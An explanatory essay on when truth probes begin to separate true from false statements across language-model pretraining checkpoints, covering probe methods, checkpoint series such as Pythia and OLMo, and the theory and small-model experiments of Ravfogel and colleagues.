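# When language models come to separate true from false statements during pretraining

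## Truth probes, training checkpoints and how an onset is dated

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Pretraining is the long first phase of its training. A program repeatedly feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a step, and pretraining takes hundreds of thousands of them. Nobody labels the text as true or false, but researchers can often tell whether a statement is true from a finished model's internal numbers alone, using a linear classifier called a truth probe. A probe fitted on plain statements may fail on negated ones.

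Few studies have examined when during pretraining a truth probe starts to succeed. This can't be determined from the finished model alone, but checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, can help. Experimenters can fit the same kind of probe on each checkpoint and plot the scores over training. The shape of that curve is the evidence on timing.

### How a truth probe works

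A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to that token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation here is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it produces 320 activations for a ten-token sentence.

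A language model's activation at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada", no activation before the last word can reflect that the statement is false, so a probe has to take its data from the end of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark tested this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They ran models on a prompt that ended with the Chicago statement and a request for a verdict, then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The replacements that pushed the verdict from FALSE towards TRUE were at the city name, the statement's last word, the full stop after it, and the positions from which the model produces its verdict. Marks and Tegmark took their probe data from the full stop. At the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflect only which word it is,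 so statements ending in "China" cluster together whether or not they are true.

A truth probe is trained on statements labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries, so that the statements differed in little except their truth. The experimenter feeds each statement to the model, records the activation x at a chosen token and layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from x.

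Logistic regression is the usual choice. It fits coefficients w and an offset b so that σ(w·x + b) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, where w·x multiplies w and the activation x entry by entry and sums the products, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as the truth direction. In an imaginary network with two numbers per activation, if true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), the truth direction is (2, 0). A new statement with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5, and one with activation (1.2, 4) scores 2.4. The midpoint between the two averages scores 4, so the probe labels the first statement true and the second false.

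The methods can give different directions from the same data. Logistic regression favours the boundary with the widest margin, which tilts when an unrelated feature overlaps with truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means classified about as well, and that changing activations along its direction had more effect on the model's output.

A probe has to be tested on statements it was not fitted to. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a flat boundary can divide 1,000 statements into almost any two groups, even random ones, so success on the fitting data is not evidence that the model separates true from false statements. Held-out statements from the same template are an easier test than statements on another topic or with another sentence structure, and a probe may well pass the easier test at an earlier checkpoint.

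### Scoring a probe

Most studies report accuracy or AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statements with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are above all three false ones, and the one with 0.4 is above two of them. The probe orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, and its error (1 minus AUROC) is 0.11. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

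Accuracy on these six statements depends on the cut-off. The probe gets four right at 0.5 and five at 0.35. AUROC needs no cut-off, and unlike accuracy, it does not rise merely because one class outnumbers the other. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small models mostly on data in which 99% of sequences were true, but fitted and tested their probes on sets that were half true and half false. On the training mixture, a classifier that always answered "true" would have been 99% accurate.

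"True" in these studies means agreement with the experimenter's labels. Marks and Tegmark restrict the labels to simple, uncontroversial statements of fact. Ravfogel and colleagues, who aim to explain in theory how truth directions arise, define the true answer as the one that appears most often for a given subject in the training data. The two definitions agree on the capital of France but would disagree on a myth that most web pages repeat, where a probe that uses labels from an encyclopaedia would mark the majority answer as false.

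A successful probe shows that information about whether a statement is true can be decoded from the activations. It does not show that the model uses that information, because the probe is not part of the network. Testing for use requires changing the activations along the truth direction and checking whether the output changes. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, since it may be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

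### The released checkpoint series

Many developers publish only a model's final weights, so the research on timing depends on a few families of open models whose makers also released checkpoints and training data.

Pythia, from EleutherAI, is the oldest and most regular of these suites. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and saved 154 checkpoints of each: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so the full 143,000 steps use about 300 billion. All sizes processed the same data in the same order, and researchers can recover the contents of any batch with the published tools. The team also trained a second copy of the suite on the same data with near-duplicate documents removed. This left only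 207 billion tokens, so these models began repeating the data at about step 98,700.

Amber is a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, split 1.26 trillion tokens into 360 equal chunks and saved a checkpoint for each, so neighbouring checkpoints are 3.5 billion tokens apart. With batches of 2,240 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, that is roughly 760 steps. The training loss became undefined on four chunks, so the team skipped them and reused the first four chunks at the end. The team also did not save the optimizer's running averages, which set the size of each adjustment, so every restart reset them. A kink in a curve from Amber could therefore come from a restart. Checkpoint numbers also need care, because *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists Amber checkpoints up to number 410, although Liu and colleagues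 released 360.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops the OLMo models. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, used about 4 million tokens a step and released more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps. For OLMo-2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, used a batch twice as large for the 13B model as for the 7B, so each step of the 13B model covers twice as much text. Ai2 lists the last step and token count of each main run in its code repository, *OLMo*, and promises checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. A short second stage on selected data follows the main run. For the 7B model, Ai2 ran this stage three times with the data in different orders and averaged the results, so the final model is not the last point on any single training curve. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all intermediate checkpoints of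 the third generation.

| Model | Tokens per step | Steps in main run | Tokens in main run | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2,097,152 | 143,000 | 300 billion | 154 |
| Amber 7B | up to 4,587,520 | about 274,000 | 1.26 trillion | 360 |
| OLMo 7B | 4,194,304 | about 587,000 | 2.46 trillion | over 500 |
| OLMo-2 1B | about 2,097,000 | 1,907,359 | 4.0 trillion | at least every 1,000 steps |
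| OLMo-2 7B | 4,194,304 | 928,646 | 3.9 trillion | at least every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo-2 13B | 8,388,608 | 596,057 | 5.0 trillion | at least every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo-3 7B | 4,194,304 | 1,413,814 | 5.9 trillion | all intermediate ones |
| OLMo-3 32B | 8,388,608 | about 656,000 | 5.5 trillion | all intermediate ones |

The step counts for Amber and OLMo 7B, and the tokens per step for OLMo-2 1B, are divisions of the published totals.

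Step numbers can't be compared directly across models, because the number of tokens per step varies. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) matches two sizes of OLMo-3 by the amount of text processed, and 8.4 billion tokens correspond to step 2,000 of the 7B model but step 1,000 of the 32B model. Published conversions from steps to tokens can also be wrong. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) puts step 1.4 million of OLMo-3 7B at about 10 trillion tokens, but at 4,194,304 tokens per step the total is 5.9 trillion, the figure Ettinger and colleagues report.

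### Onset, sudden and gradual

The onset of a measure is the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated threshold. The choice of threshold can change the date a good deal. If a probe's AUROC at Pythia's steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 were 0.55, 0.62, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.91, a threshold of 0.6 would put the onset at step 2,000, after 4.2 billion tokens, and a threshold of 0.9 would put it at step 5,000, after 10.5 billion.

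A worthless probe can also cross a low threshold by chance. On a test set of 100 true and 100 false statements, its AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.04, and it exceeds 0.6 a little under 1% of the time. An experimenter who tries 32 layers and keeps the best would see a false onset in about a fifth of cases if the layers were independent. Because they are not, the real figure is lower, but still well above 1%. Scores can also fall during training. Liu and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on all 360 Amber checkpoints, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell before it rose. With a curve like that, it is safer to require that the measure also stay above the threshold at the following checkpoints.

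"Sudden" and "gradual" have no agreed cut-offs, and the same curve can look like either depending on the horizontal axis. One workable rule uses the stretch of training in which the measure makes the middle 80% of its total gain. On a linear axis, the rise counts as sudden if that stretch is less than a twentieth of the run. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, it counts as sudden if the number of steps less than doubles over the stretch.

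Whether a rise in probe accuracy looks sudden depends on the axis. In Pythia, a rise from step 1,000 to step 8,000 covers 4.9% of the run, so it looks abrupt on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis it looks gradual, because the amount of text has grown eightfold. A rise from step 60,000 to step 90,000 covers a fifth of the run but only a factor of 1.5 in text, so it looks gradual on a linear axis and much steeper on a logarithmic one. A linear axis shows how much of the training budget the change took, and a logarithmic axis shows how much text it took relative to what the model had already processed. A claim that truth "emerges suddenly" is therefore incomplete without the axis. Very early steps are also harder to compare with later ones, because developers raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) from near zero over the first 2,000 steps in Amber and OLMo-2, so those steps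 change the weights less.

Checkpoints can only show that a change happened between two points in training. Suppose a probe scores 0.52 at one checkpoint and 0.95 at the next available one. The score may have jumped within a few steps just after the first checkpoint or just before the second, or it may have climbed evenly between them, and the two scores can't distinguish these cases. We can conclude only that the probe crossed the threshold somewhere between the checkpoints, and that the rise from 0.52 to 0.95 took no longer than the gap between them.

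Many studies use only some of the released checkpoints, which widens the gap between measurements. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia's steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and then every 10,000th. A jump between steps 3,000 and 13,000 could therefore have happened at any point from 6.3 to 27.3 billion tokens, a more than fourfold range. Logarithmic sampling keeps the ratio between neighbouring checkpoints constant, so the absolute gap grows. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens, each about two and a half times as far into training as the one before. The first gap is about 1.5 billion tokens and the last is more than 2 trillion.

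Denser checkpoints, where they exist, make the date of an onset more precise. Ai2 later repeated the start of the OLMo-2 1B run and released the result as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. The checkpoints that this series shares with the official model are 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, apart, so the re-run narrows the interval containing an early change to 2.1 billion tokens. It starts from the same initial weights, but training on this hardware is not exactly repeatable, and Ai2 warns that the two runs are not identical. A date from the re-run applies to the official model only to the extent that their scores agree at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000.

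## Why predicting text could reward tracking truth

Pretraining rewards only better predictions, so a truth direction can form either because separating true statements from false ones improves predictions or as a by-product of another change that does. Ravfogel and colleagues argue for the first explanation, although their mathematics relies more on the second.

The argument rests on the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. If a model's activations encode that an earlier statement was false, the model can raise the probability of "flat" after "the Earth is" and so predict the text better.

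### How much a model saves

To measure the benefit, Ravfogel and colleagues define an artificial language. Every training example has four tokens, x y x' y', where x and x' are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y' are answers, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one right answer, g(x). For each example, the generator draws a hidden variable T, which is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If T = 1, both answers are right. If T = 0, the generator picks both answers at random from the set A of all answers, so each is still right with probability 1/|A|.

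The wording doesn't reveal T, so a model can infer T only by checking whether y matches g(x), and it can do that only after it has stored the correct answers. Once it has, the first pair is almost conclusive. If ρ is 0.8 and there are 512 possible answers, a correct first answer means that T = 1 with probability 0.9995.

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In base 2 the loss is measured in bits, so a token given a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. With ρ = 0.8 and 512 answers, as before, a model that uses T has zero loss on the last token, y', in true examples, where it can be certain of g(x'), and a loss of 9 bits in false ones, where all 512 answers are equally likely. Its average loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 bits. A model that ignores T does best by giving g(x') a probability of 0.8004 and each of the other 511 answers 0.0004 in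 every example, for an average loss of 2.517 bits. Using T lowers the average loss by 0.717 bits.

As the number of answers grows, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

| ρ | Average saving (bits) | Saving on each true example | Saving on each false example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.014 | 6.64 |
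| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 9.97 |

The last two columns are log₂(1/ρ) and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)), and weighting them by ρ and 1 − ρ gives the average saving. As false examples become rarer, a model saves more bits on each one by using T but fewer bits on average. At ρ = 0.99 the average saving is a twelfth of its value at 0.5, and most of it comes from the 1% of examples that are false. Such a small saving would be expected to delay the truth signal, and a higher ρ did delay it in the models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained.

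For real text, the saving on y' is at most H₂(ρ). The saving is the information that T carries about y', which can't exceed the entropy of T, however the false answers are distributed. It is smaller still if the truth of one statement only weakly predicts the truth of the next. But the artificial examples contain only one answer that benefits, while a web page may contain dozens of later claims, each of which becomes a little easier to predict.

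### A one-layer model that can do it

Ravfogel and colleagues then show how a very small transformer could compute T. It handles N subjects and N answers, and its activations consist of 4N + 3 numbers, each with a fixed meaning. The first 2N record the token at the current position (e_x for subject x and e_y for answer y), three record the position itself (p₁, p₂, p₃), and 2N hold the scores for the next token (u_x and u_y). Attention is uniform, so each position receives the plain average of what the tokens so far contribute. Training changes only the value matrix W, which determines those contributions. The model adds the average to the activation, divides the result by its length, which is a simple form of layer normalisation, and turns the scores into probabilities.

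With 20 subjects and ρ = 0.8, blocks of W appeared in a regular order. The earliest block makes each subject raise the score of its answer, so "France" pushes towards "Paris" as the next token. At about the same time the position entries start to determine whether a subject or an answer comes next. Later, each subject comes to subtract its own entry e_x, and each answer comes to lower its own score as the next token. The last block makes each answer add the entry of the subject it belongs to, so "Paris" adds e_France. In symbols:

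W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

All four coefficients are positive, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose right answer is y.

The sum of the two lines matters because every position after the first pair receives it. For "France" and "Paris", the subject contributes −α₁ e_France + β₁ u_Paris and the answer contributes α₂ e_France − β₂ u_Paris. The matching terms have opposite signs, so they partly cancel, or fully cancel if α₁ = α₂ and β₁ = β₂. For "France" and "Rome", the answer contributes α₂ e_Italy − β₂ u_Rome, which shares no entries with the subject's contribution, so all four terms survive. The sum is therefore longer after a wrong answer, and its squared length is greater by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

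Without normalisation, a linear probe can't detect that a vector is longer, and it can't separate true from false at the answer token. The proof of this half of Theorem 2 uses two true pairs, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, and two false pairs, France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the answer, so the two true activations have the same sum as the two false ones. A linear probe must therefore give both groups the same total score, so it can't place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

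Normalisation removes the obstacle. Before it, the entry p₂ at the answer token is always 1, and afterwards it is 1 divided by the length of the activation. A shorter vector therefore has a larger p₂, and a probe that looks at this one entry separates the two classes. The other half of Theorem 2 is that, with normalisation, a linear separator exists whenever 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ ≠ 0. If also α₁ = α₂ = α, β₁ = β₂ = β and γ₁ = γ₂ (the γs are the strengths of the position blocks), the theorem gives a margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest activation, of at least

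δ = (1 / 2√2) · (1 − 1/√(1 + α² + β²))

A small case shows that this margin is the wrong size. Let α = β = 1 and let the γs be equal, so that the position blocks cancel at the answer token. For a true pair, the contributions from W also cancel, leaving the activation e_y + p₂, which has squared length 2. For a false pair, four extra terms remain. Attention averages over two tokens, so each term has a coefficient of ½ and adds ¼ to the squared length, bringing it to 3. After normalisation, the p₂ component is 1/√2 = 0.707 for the true pair and 1/√3 = 0.577 for the false one. The boundary midway between them is at 0.642, and the margin is 0.065.

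The printed proof has 6 in place of 3. It carries the factor ½ in the formulas for the activations and then omits its square, ¼, when it computes the squared lengths, and that is how the theorem arrives at a margin of 0.149. With the factor restored, the formula is

δ = (1 / 2√2) · (1 − 1/√(1 + (α² + β²)/4))

The proof also sets the offset of the boundary to half the difference between the two values of p₂, which would put both classes on the same side. It should be half their sum. None of this affects the conclusion that the classes are linearly separable, which depends only on the lengths being different.

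The same difference in length also makes the model more confident after a true pair, which is how it collects the saving in loss. At the second subject, x', the activation contains a score for the right answer g(x'). Normalisation divides it by a smaller number after a true pair, so the score is higher and the resulting probabilities are more peaked. By Theorem 1, after a true pair the score F of g(x') beats that of every other token k by at least

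F(x, g(x), x')_g(x') − max F(x, g(x), x')_k ≥ min(β₁, β₂) / (3√(c + (β₁ − β₂ + γ̄)² + (β₁ + γ̄)²))

where γ̄ is the combined strength of the position blocks and c = 2 + (γ̄²(2N − 2) + 2α₁² + β₁²)/9. (The theorem writes the numerator as β₁ − max(0, β₁ − β₂), which is the same thing.) After a false pair the gap is exactly 0. The first subject has also pushed up the score of its own answer, and with no matching "Paris" to cancel that push, the answers to the two subjects tie.

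With all four coefficients at 1 and γ̄ = 0, the bound is 0.18 and the actual gap is 0.27. The bound is loose because the proof again leaves out a factor from the averaging, this time 1/9. Larger coefficients make the effect on the probabilities easier to see. With 20 facts and coefficients of 5, the model gives the right second answer a probability of 0.98 after a true pair and 0.36 after a false one. After a false pair, it also gives 0.36 to the first subject's correct answer. The best possible prediction after a false pair gives each of the 20 answers 0.05, so this mechanism achieves much, but not all, of the possible reduction in loss.

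### Why recall comes first in the theory

Theorem 3 concerns how gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, arrives at these blocks. It drops the position entries and starts from W = 0. It then takes two steps on the loss for predicting y from x, followed by one step on the loss for predicting y' from x, y and x', each with a step size proportional to N. The result is

W = Σ_x (β₁ u_g(x) − α₁ e_x) e_xᵀ + Σ_y (α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y) e_yᵀ + O(1/N)

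which is the pattern above plus entries that shrink as N grows.

Each step has an understandable cause. The step from zero stores the facts, because raising the score of g(x) is the only thing that helps. On the next step normalisation matters. Since the activation always ends up with the same length, the model can make the answer's share of it larger by shrinking everything else, and the most prominent other thing is the subject's own entry e_x. Hence the subtraction of e_x. (The proof gives this subtraction a coefficient of 1. Its own intermediate line gives 1/(2√2), about 0.35, but the signs come out the same.)

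In the last step the model has to predict the answer for x', but the first fact still affects the scores. "France" has raised the score of "Paris", which doesn't help if the second subject is Italy. In true examples "Paris" always follows "France", so gradient descent cancels what "France" added by giving the token "Paris" exactly the opposite contribution. This cancellation produces a comparison between the stored answer and the observed one.

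This explanation differs from the one about saving bits. False examples contribute only terms of order 1/N to each of the three steps. The blocks form even at ρ = 1, when the training data contain no false statements and H₂(ρ) is zero. Ravfogel and colleagues found both the linear separation and the sharper predictions in the one-layer model in that case too. So in this model the truth code needs a stored fact, a second prediction that the stored fact interferes with, and normalisation, but no reward for detecting falsehood.

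The result depends on the model being unable to shift attention away from the first pair. Ravfogel and colleagues also analyse what happens if the attention weights can change once W has formed. On true examples, the gradient then moves attention towards x' and off the first pair, which removes the clutter without any comparison. They found that no truth signal forms at ρ = 1 when attention is trainable. The signal does form when some examples are false, but their analysis doesn't explain why. One conjecture, based on the entropy argument, is that moving attention off the first pair now increases the loss.

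In the theory, a model has to store g before it can develop a truth signal, because the signal comes from a comparison with g. Theorem 3 partly assumes this order by prescribing which loss each step uses. But the simulated model trained on all the losses at once, and its blocks appeared in nearly the same order, though its two answer blocks appeared one after the other and the theorem produces them together. The three theorems don't determine how long the gap between recall and the truth signal should be, and the theory's three very large steps in a model with fixed embeddings can't be converted into Pythia's training steps.

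There are also reasons to doubt that large models use this mechanism. The artificial language has one relation and one answer per subject. In real text, "France" has a capital, a currency and a president, and the model has to look up the right one. Real errors also aren't spread evenly over all possible answers. Ravfogel and colleagues present their model as a proof of concept, and they found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B.

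### Do false statements cluster in real text?

The entropy argument assumes more about the world than the one-layer model does, because it depends on false statements tending to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the dataset from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators marked whether each event took place. They kept the 71,274 events in the training portion whose labels expressed certainty, spread over 2,913 articles. Of these events, 2.09% are "certain-false". If the labels were independent, two events from the same article would both be certain-false with a probability of 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed figure is 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false events also varies across articles 1.23 times as much as expected by chance.

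They also report a chi-squared statistic, given as 4.17 × 10³ in the main text and 4.174 in the appendix. The appendix figure is probably a misprint of 4,174. With 2,913 articles, the expected value under independence is around 2,900, so 4.174 would be far too low, and only the larger value is compatible with the reported p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The p-value deserves little weight, because the articles average only half a certain-false event each and the chi-squared approximation is poor for counts that small.

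The clustering is real, but it is a clustering of events that an article describes as not happening, rather than of false statements. Li and colleagues use the certain-false label for an event that is "certain not to happen or have happened", and they told annotators to judge from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" is certain-false there, even though the sentence is true. If an article stated as fact that a battle took place when it never did, the annotators would have marked the battle as certain to have happened.

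The source of the articles makes it worse. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but the texts come from an earlier dataset, *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which uses the introductions of English Wikipedia articles on major events. An encyclopaedia is a poor place to look for clusters of falsehoods. Nearly a third of these articles are about military conflicts, and some accounts of battles will contain more failed assaults and abandoned retreats than others. The annotation rules can also produce clustering by themselves, because annotators must label an event certain-false if it is a precondition of a later certain-false event in the same article.

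Even at face value, the association is weak. Given one certain-false event, the chance that another event from the same article is certain-false rises from about 2.1% to about 4.3%. If we treat the published rates as the joint distribution of a pair, learning one event's label reduces the uncertainty about the other's by about 0.0003 bits, out of 0.15. The artificial language assumes that the truth of the first answer determines the truth of the second, which at ρ = 0.99 reduces the uncertainty by 0.08 bits. A proper test of the hypothesis would check claims from ordinary web pages against outside sources and see whether the errors cluster by page. I expect it would find some clustering, since conspiracy sites exist, but the MAVEN-Fact numbers don't show it.

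A language model's behaviour gives the hypothesis some indirect support. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a finished model from Meta, simple statements about which language a person speaks, each preceded by similar statements that were all true or all false. Over 128 sets of sentences, two false statements in front cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of 4.55 compared with two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, because a model trained on text in which falsehoods cluster should become less confident in the right answer after a few false statements.

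Other explanations fit the result equally well, though. The context and the test sentence concern the same relation, so the model could be continuing a pattern in the context, which pairs people with the wrong language. Language models continue many kinds of patterns, including ones that can't have appeared in pretraining. The experiment shows that false context affects a trained model, but showing that co-occurrence in the training data is the reason would require comparing models trained on clustered and unclustered falsehoods.

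### When the source gives truth away

In the artificial language, a model has to check each answer against memory because nothing else distinguishes true examples from false ones. Real text contains other clues. An article by a health agency and a post on a conspiracy site differ in vocabulary, tone and layout, and a reader who knows nothing about vaccines could still sort most such pages correctly. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models use such clues. The paper treats text as the output of many agents, such as newspapers or individual posters. Agents that tend to be truthful share features, which form what the paper calls a truthful persona. A model that represents the persona behind a text can then predict whether its claims will be true, including claims on subjects it has never seen that agent write about.

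Joshi and colleagues' evidence from a large model comes from Alpaca, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. They trained linear probes to predict, from the activations for the question alone, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The best layer reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%, modestly above chance. Because Alpaca had not yet produced an answer, the probe can't have been detecting whether a statement was true. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

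Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, briefly continuing its training on a small, chosen set of examples. Training on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers on the remaining questions from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The questions are factually unrelated, so the tuning can't have taught the model the answers to the others. Tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and have "no" as the right answer, so the model could have learned simply to say "no", as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, the truthful tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while the untruthful tuning lowered it to 31%.

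One experiment linked the persona to the training data by training small transformers on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the agent that produced it. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same expression might equal 5 under the true one (addition) and 1 under the false one (subtraction). In one version of the data, two agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and two others at most 20%. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group to discover. Probes were fitted to predict whether the model's next answer would be true, then tested on operators they hadn't been fitted to. They did better when the data had a truthful group, at every number of operators tried from 8 to 20. Without one, their scores varied widely from run to run. The experiment compares finished models, so it can't show when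 during training the change happens. Each equation also begins with the agent's name, which makes the agent much easier to identify than the source of a text on the web.

Ravfogel and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona idea. Both assume that truth comes in clusters, but they differ on what a model needs to tell the clusters apart. If style is enough, a model could separate reliable from unreliable text early in pretraining, well before it can recall the facts in question. That wouldn't help with pairs such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Canada", which have the same style. A probe can succeed on these pairs only once the model has stored something about the cities, and the one-layer model also stores facts before it separates true from false. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether truthful agents share a style or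 a set of beliefs. If they share beliefs, the persona account also requires stored facts and gives no reason to expect the separation to appear earlier.

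## Small models trained from scratch

Researchers have to search billions of documents to learn how often a fact appears in a large model's training data, or which statements in that data are false. When they train a small model on generated text, they know both exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on the artificial language from their theory, in which each example has the form x y x' y' (subject, answer, subject, answer), and fitted truth probes to the activations as training went on.

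The main runs use 512 subjects, 512 answers and ρ = 0.99, so 1% of examples have random answers in both places. The models have one to three layers and 256-dimensional activations. Each layer has a single attention head followed by normalisation, without the feedforward block that processes each position separately in an ordinary transformer. In the theory, training changes only the value matrix W, but in these runs it changes everything, including the token vectors and the attention weights, which set how much each position draws on the earlier ones. The theory also assumes that the token vectors are all at right angles to one another, which is impossible here because 1,024 tokens share 256 dimensions.

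Each run has 50,000 steps of 128 examples and takes at most half an hour. The published scores are averages over five random seeds. The probes are logistic regressions fitted on balanced sets, separately at the first answer y and at the second subject x'.

### Recall first, truth much later

The one-layer model stores the facts within about 1,000 steps, by which time each subject has appeared about 500 times. It then predicts the right second answer in over 99% of true examples. It also gives the right second answer a probability near 1 in false examples, even though all 512 answers are equally likely there. This is close to the best a model can do without using the first pair.

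The probe at x' begins to succeed only after about 7,500 steps, or about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the probability of the right second answer falls in the false examples. The model's predictions now depend on whether the first pair was true, and the loss on the last token can fall from 0.170 bits towards 0.090, the lowest possible value.

Ravfogel and colleagues call the rise in the probe's score abrupt, and they plot it on a linear axis. The choice of axis matters less here than it does for Pythia, because the rise would also look sudden on a logarithmic axis. It starts near step 7,500 and takes fewer than 2,500 steps (a twentieth of the run), so the step count much less than doubles during the rise.

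By step 7,500 the model has processed about 9,600 false examples. They contain about 19,200 wrong pairs, at most 7% of the 261,632 possible ones. The probe's success on randomly drawn false pairs therefore can't depend on the model having been trained on those pairs, so something in the network has to compare the observed answer with the stored one.

### What moves the onset

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven values of ρ between 0.5 and 1. Truth becomes separable later as ρ rises, but it still becomes separable at ρ = 0.999.

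Part of the delay must come from the rarity of false examples. At ρ = 0.99 a batch contains 1.3 of them on average, and at ρ = 0.999 about 88% of batches contain none. But the onset doesn't come after a fixed number of false examples. At ρ = 0.99 it comes after 9,600, while the plot for the different values of ρ covers about 20,000 steps, which include about 2,600 false examples at ρ = 0.999.

The delay also grows more slowly than the benefit of tracking truth shrinks. Tracking truth saves a seventh as many bits at 0.999 as at 0.99, yet the onset is less than three times as late. One possible reason is that the optimizer, Adam, divides each adjustment by the recent size of the gradient, so a weak signal can still move the weights at a reasonable speed. This is a guess, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave a theory of the timing to future work.

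When every example is true (ρ = 1), the probe never succeeds, although the simplified model, which has fixed attention, predicts that it should. In this case, trainable attention quickly settles on the current token, x'.

To explain this, Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the first adjustment to the attention weights in a version of the model without normalisation, where attention depends only on position. For the sequence France, Paris, Italy, they assume that the model splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "Rome". The adjustment is then proportional to about −β/2 for France, 0 for Paris and +β/2 for Italy, where β is how strongly a subject raises the score of its own answer. Attention to France falls because France raises the score of "Paris", which is the wrong answer here.

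The calculation is meant to start from the finished matrix W, but its even split of probability does not occur there. In W, the answer "Paris" cancels the effect of France, and nearly all the probability goes to "Rome". The even split belongs to an earlier state, in which subjects already raise the scores of their answers but the answers have no effect yet. The three values are right for that state, so the explanation still works, provided that attention starts to move as soon as the model has stored the facts and before the comparison has formed.

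The calculation doesn't explain why the truth signal still appears at ρ = 0.999, where 999 of every 1,000 examples push attention the same way. If the rare false examples push it back, so that attention leaves the first pair early and returns later, that would explain the long delay between recall and the truth signal. Saving the attention weights during the delay would show whether this happens, which the published attention patterns can't do because they come from trained models.

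The size of the model and the number of facts also affect the result. Ravfogel and colleagues give the probe's AUROC at x' at the end of training, for one-layer models with ρ = 0.99:

| Number of subjects | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

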